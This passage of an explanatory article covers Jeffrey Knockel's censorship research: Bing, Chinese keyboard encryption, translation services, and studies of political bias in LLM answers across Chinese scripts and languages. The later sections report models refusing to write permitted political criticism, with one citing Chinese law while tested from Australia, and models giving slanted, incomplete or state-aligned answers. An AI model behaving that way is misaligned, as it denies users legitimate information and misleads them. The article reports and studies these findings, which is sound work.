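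Knockel and Ruan could not establish the cause. The censored names varied over time, which suggested an accident more than a deliberate policy. Bing's suggestions in the United States were also unusually similar to those on its China site, so the two may have shared data. People in China may have searched less for sensitive subjects and so influenced suggestions elsewhere, but that would not explain why Bing also hid Xi Jinping's name, which they have no reason to avoid searching for.

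A follow-up by Knockel, Ken Kato and Emile Dirks compared eight search platforms operating in China. Citizen Lab (2023) found that Bing's censorship there in many ways exceeded that of its Chinese competitors, such as Baidu.

### Keyboards that reveal what people type

Knockel also looks for security flaws that would let third parties spy on users. Cloud-based Chinese keyboards are an obvious subject because they send keystrokes over the network before an app such as Signal can encrypt the message. In August 2023, he, Zoë Reichert and Mona Wang reported that Sogou's keyboard used faulty custom encryption, which let a network eavesdropper work out what a person was typing. Tencent, which owns Sogou, fixed the flaw before they published.

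In their 2024 study of nine vendors, the researchers could read keystrokes sent by apps from every vendor except Huawei. Knockel subtitled his conference talks on the work "Breaking network crypto in almost every popular Chinese keyboard app". Most of the vendors fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them, though some apps were still vulnerable when the study came out. The research did not establish that anyone had used the flaws to eavesdrop.

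Knockel and his colleagues have since studied apps other than keyboards. WireWatch, a joint project with Princeton University, measures the security of companies' self-designed encryption in Android apps worldwide. A February 2025 report on RedNote found problems in both its Android and iOS versions, according to the Citizen Lab. For example, the app loaded images and videos without encryption, so an eavesdropper could see what a person was looking at.

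### What companies changed

On his Bowdoin College page, Knockel writes that companies should be accountable "for every time that they violate a user's rights". This strict standard covers accidents as well as deliberate choices. He and Ruan applied it to Microsoft. They thought that the censorship in North America might well be unintentional, but argued that it could not have leaked out of China if Microsoft had not been censoring there.

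They doubted that any company could reliably offer free speech to some users while heavily censoring others. In their view, Microsoft could either stop censoring Bing in China, which would break Chinese law, or run two completely separate search engines, which would cut people in China off even further. Separation has not always worked. ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere, yet in 2020 a TikTok executive admitted that the app had censored criticism of the Chinese government under rules the executive said were no longer in force.

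Some violations are plainly deliberate. Citizen Lab gives the example of Zoom, an American company that worked with the Chinese government to close the accounts of people in the United States and disrupt video calls about the Tiananmen killings.

Companies have been more willing to fix security flaws than to stop censoring. Improving a keyboard's encryption protects its users and breaks no censorship law, but Tencent and Microsoft would have to break one to stop filtering in China. But the law does not explain every refusal. Knockel and Ruan found that Apple applied mainland China's political censorship to customers' engravings in Taiwan and Hong Kong, though no written law in either place required it. After their first report, Apple stopped doing this in Taiwan but continued in Hong Kong.

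## How did he come to study AI models, and what did he find?

Knockel had two papers at the July 2024 FOCI workshop in Bristol, one about online translation and one about language models. Samuel Ruo and Zoë Reichert, his co-authors on the translation paper, also contributed to early versions of the language model project.

### Translations with sentences missing

Someone in China who obtains an uncensored foreign article may still need a translation service to read it, and the service can leave parts out. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) tested four Chinese services (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao) and Microsoft's Bing Translate. They found more than 10,000 different automated censorship rules across the services. A forbidden phrase could make a service omit a line, a sentence or the entire translation, and only Alibaba gave any sign of the omission.

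Lantern reports that Alibaba and Bing check only the text the user enters, while Baidu and Tencent apply the same rules to the translation as well. Youdao applies different rules to the original and the translation, so a researcher who tested only one would miss some of the rules.

The news site Rest of World reported that Bing censored translations more than Baidu or Tencent did, and returned nothing if the text mentioned Xi Jinping.

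### Censorship without a rule

Mohamed Ahmed and Knockel suspected that a language model could leave things out even if nobody had given it a rule to do so. A model learns from huge amounts of text which words are likely to follow others. If censors have already removed most criticism of the Chinese government from that text, the model may be less likely to produce such criticism.

Earlier research on simpler software had found some evidence for this. In 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words relate to each other in a body of text. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, linked politically sensitive concepts with very different adjectives than embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia did.

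For *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), Ahmed and Knockel first planned to swap single words in a sentence and measure the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned to each version. OpenAI stopped providing those probabilities before they could run the test, so they redesigned it to rely only on a model's answers, much as Knockel had relied on which messages got through when he studied WeChat.

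They also checked whether censored text was available for training. Common Crawl is a free collection of more than 250 billion web pages, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. Ahmed and Knockel searched it for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from all of them except the Macao government's website. Developers could therefore easily have trained on censored text, but the search doesn't show how much of it they used or whether they filtered any out.

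On a few trial questions, the models' answers in Simplified Chinese tended to gloss over subjects such as the Communist Party's human rights record, while answers in Traditional Chinese were more critical. The two researchers presented these findings as exploratory and proposed a larger experiment.

### One question in two scripts

Rachel Greenstadt of New York University joined them for that experiment. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call the text that remains after state censorship and self-censorship have removed or altered the rest "sanitized content". Censorship bias is the slant in a model's answers that comes from training on such text. The researchers tested only Western models, because companies in China must also build deliberate restrictions into theirs.

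Mainland China mainly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional characters. The same question can be written in either script with the same words and grammar, so a difference between a model's answers can't come from a poor translation. But the characters have different computer codes, so the model receives different input. If it learned Simplified Chinese largely from mainland websites, its Simplified answers should look more like censored text.

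Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested GPT 4o and GPT 4o Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro from Google, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet from Anthropic, and Meta's Llama 3.2. They asked each model "Tell me about" a subject, ten times in each script because answers vary from one attempt to the next. The subjects were:

- 582 keywords from the lists that the Citizen Lab had gathered from Chinese services. They included 206 that were critical of the government or that it opposed, 130 associated with the government, such as "Xi Jinping", and 149 about sex.
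- 500 names drawn at random from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners in China.
- 65 political, religious and American subjects that the researchers chose themselves, such as Taiwan, Buddhism and Donald Trump.
- 491 random nouns with no political meaning, as a control. If the scripts also produced different answers about these, something other than censorship was probably involved.

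One of the paper's examples is a pair of ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in northwest China. The answer in Simplified Chinese described their language, farming, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. The answer in Traditional Chinese said that the Chinese government subjected them to surveillance, held them in concentration camps and was committing genocide.

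In other examples, the answers differed less. When asked about Tiananmen Square, ChatGPT mentioned the 1989 protests in both scripts, but only the Traditional answer said that troops had suppressed them and caused many casualties.

### Four measures of bias

The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". They called a difference between the scripts significant if a gap at least that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time when the script had no effect. They treated a significant difference as possible evidence of bias, whichever script had more refusals.

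They then excluded the refusals and used a separate program to score how positive, negative or neutral each remaining answer was. They added the positive and negative scores to measure how opinionated each answer was. They expected censorship to suppress opinions, so they counted less opinionated answers in Simplified Chinese as evidence of censorship.

For the third measure, they built CensorshipDetector, a program that scores Chinese text from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored). They trained it on 587,819 Baidu Baike articles and on Chinese Wikipedia, whose editors have rejected proposals to follow Chinese censorship rules. A higher share of "censored" answers in Simplified Chinese counted as evidence.

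CensorshipDetector sorted encyclopedia articles it had not seen with 99.98 percent accuracy. It could have simply learned to distinguish the two encyclopedias' styles, so the researchers also tested it on news. It correctly classified 93 percent of 3,007 Chinese state media articles and 87 percent of 2,032 articles from the New York Times's Chinese edition, or 91 percent overall. This is a better test, but those publications also differ in style and coverage, so the program may still be relying partly on differences other than censorship.

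Lastly, the researchers trained separate word embeddings on the models' answers in each script. They measured how strongly each subject was associated with 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives, and counted weaker associations in Simplified Chinese as evidence.

### What the models' answers showed

All seven models showed evidence of bias on at least one measure when the researchers asked in Chinese. For each measure, the table gives the number of models that showed evidence of bias, then the number left after excluding those that also had a significant result for the neutral nouns.

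| Measure | Models with evidence of bias | Of these, also significant for neutral nouns | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 |
| Opinion | 4 | GPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 |
| CensorshipDetector | 4 | Llama 3.2 | 3 |
| Word embeddings | 3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 |

The last column follows from the results in Ahmed and colleagues' appendix, though they do not give it themselves. Five models still have at least one sign of bias on this stricter count, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 have none.

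The stricter count may be too strict in some cases. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the difference in opinion was significant for the neutral nouns, but the evidence for a difference was far stronger for the sensitive subjects. But there were 1,147 sensitive subjects and only 491 nouns, and a larger sample makes a gap of the same size easier to detect. The researchers did not report a direct test of whether the gap was larger for sensitive subjects.

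The refusals are hard to explain by censorship. The models refused 9,835 times in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in Simplified, whereas training on censored text would be expected to cause more refusals in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, and only GPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so the companies' own safety rules probably explain many of them. Ahmed and colleagues counted differences in both directions because they might reveal uneven safety training between the scripts. But they define censorship bias as bias from sanitized content, which does not include uneven safety training. If only extra refusals in Simplified count, two of the five models left in the table's first row remain.

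CensorshipDetector classified a substantial share of the Claude models' Traditional Chinese answers as censored but almost none of their Simplified Chinese ones, which does not fit the hypothesis.

The pattern of opinions is closer to what censorship would produce than a general lack of opinion is. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive about pro-government subjects in Simplified Chinese and about dissidents in Traditional Chinese. These are averages without significance tests.

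The researchers also asked their questions in English and told the models to answer in one script or the other. Across the four measures and seven models, 15 of 28 results were significant for the sensitive subjects and 13 of 28 for the neutral nouns, compared with 17 and 8 for questions in Chinese. The English results are therefore much weaker evidence of censorship.

One of the English results may also come from a counting error. Llama refused 178 times in Traditional Chinese and 161 times in Simplified, yet the appendix reports a highly statistically significant difference. Llama failed to follow the instruction to answer in Chinese 975 times for Traditional and 22 times for Simplified, and some of those failures may have been counted as refusals.

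### The researchers' own caveats

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledged that they could make only limited claims about causes, because the companies had not published their training data. Differences in culture between the places that use each script, or in the amount of text available in each, might also explain the results. Chinese speakers around the world use both scripts, in places with and without censorship. The programs that judged the answers may also have been biased.

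They replied that they had found far more evidence of bias for sensitive subjects than for neutral ones, which favours censorship as the explanation. That argument is reasonable for questions in Chinese. They added that the cause matters less to users than the difference in answers.

Running many tests also makes some false positives likely, and the researchers did not correct for this. They argued that most of their results for sensitive subjects were significant, which chance alone would not produce. The published figures support this argument. Under the Bonferroni correction, a strict method that divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, 13 of the 17 significant results for questions in Chinese would remain significant. A more serious problem is that the tests appear to treat the ten answers to each question as independent. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so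 the results probably look more certain than they are.

### Advice to developers and users

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt were most concerned about Chinese speakers abroad. Many read news in Chinese but avoid mainland sources, and the researchers predicted that they would choose foreign chatbots for the same reason. People who had left China to escape censorship could then encounter it again without realizing it. The researchers knew of no study of which chatbots these people use.

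They said AI companies should extend their commitments to "safety" and "responsibility" to cover censorship bias. They wanted developers to remove sanitized content from training data, work to reduce the bias, and keep models from behaving very differently across languages. They also asked for more openness about training data so that outsiders could test the explanation properly.

The researchers advised users to be careful when asking about sensitive subjects, especially in a language used mainly where censorship is heavy. They also recommended smaller models, but their results don't clearly support this. For questions in Chinese, GPT 4o Mini showed bias on fewer measures than GPT 4o, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed it on more measures than their larger counterparts. The researchers thought Anthropic's models seemed least affected, although Llama 3.2 had the fewest signs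 of bias across the English and Chinese questions combined.

### What research in 2026 adds

Newer models have replaced the seven in the study, but researchers have since tested the idea behind it in other ways, including on more recent models.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for passages that matched text the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The team, which included Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who had compared the two encyclopedias, found 3.1 million matching documents. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of the dataset and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who followed the advice to remove sanitized content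 would have to do much more than exclude those sites.

The team also ran a training experiment, which Ahmed and colleagues could not do. They further trained Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, on Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. This is direct evidence that training data can shift a model's political answers. But the team tested the effect of adding government text, and did not separately test the effect of removing criticism, which is another way censorship works.

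For commercial models, the team compared answers in Chinese and English. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, the result was no different from chance, so this control worked better than the neutral nouns had. Chinese and English differ in more than their script, which is a weakness that Ahmed and colleagues avoided. The team found a similar pattern across 37 countries, although this is only a correlation. They repeated three of their six studies on the newest models available at publication, with similar results.

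Waight and colleagues cautioned that none of their studies is decisive on its own. Roberts stressed that they had found no evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments.

According to Fortune's report on the research in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. These figures give little support to the idea that Anthropic's models are generally less affected, though the two studies measured different things.

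Osmonbekov also covered a July report by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The board asked ten models to write political criticism, and they refused an average of 34 percent of the time for countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for freer ones. In one refusal, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote that criticizing government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the board ran its tests from Australia. A model might therefore refuse because it applies another country's laws, whether or not it learned from sanitized text. But the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour offers only clues to the real cause.

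Deliberate censorship in Chinese-made models is a separate problem, and it has a larger effect on refusals. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese-made models refused much more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese-made models and the rest was larger.

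Refusals may also become a less useful sign of censorship. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who cite the study by Ahmed and colleagues, tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that promoted the government's version of events, and the effect appeared in every model. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while these answers became more common. A user who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but may not notice when a fluent answer leaves something out.

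Fortune's article does not quote Knockel or mention his study. His colleagues at the Citizen Lab have written about other uses of AI by repressive governments. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, for example, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on leading AI companies to help stop governments from using American technology against people abroad. Knockel's papers with Ahmed discuss AI in relation to censorship.
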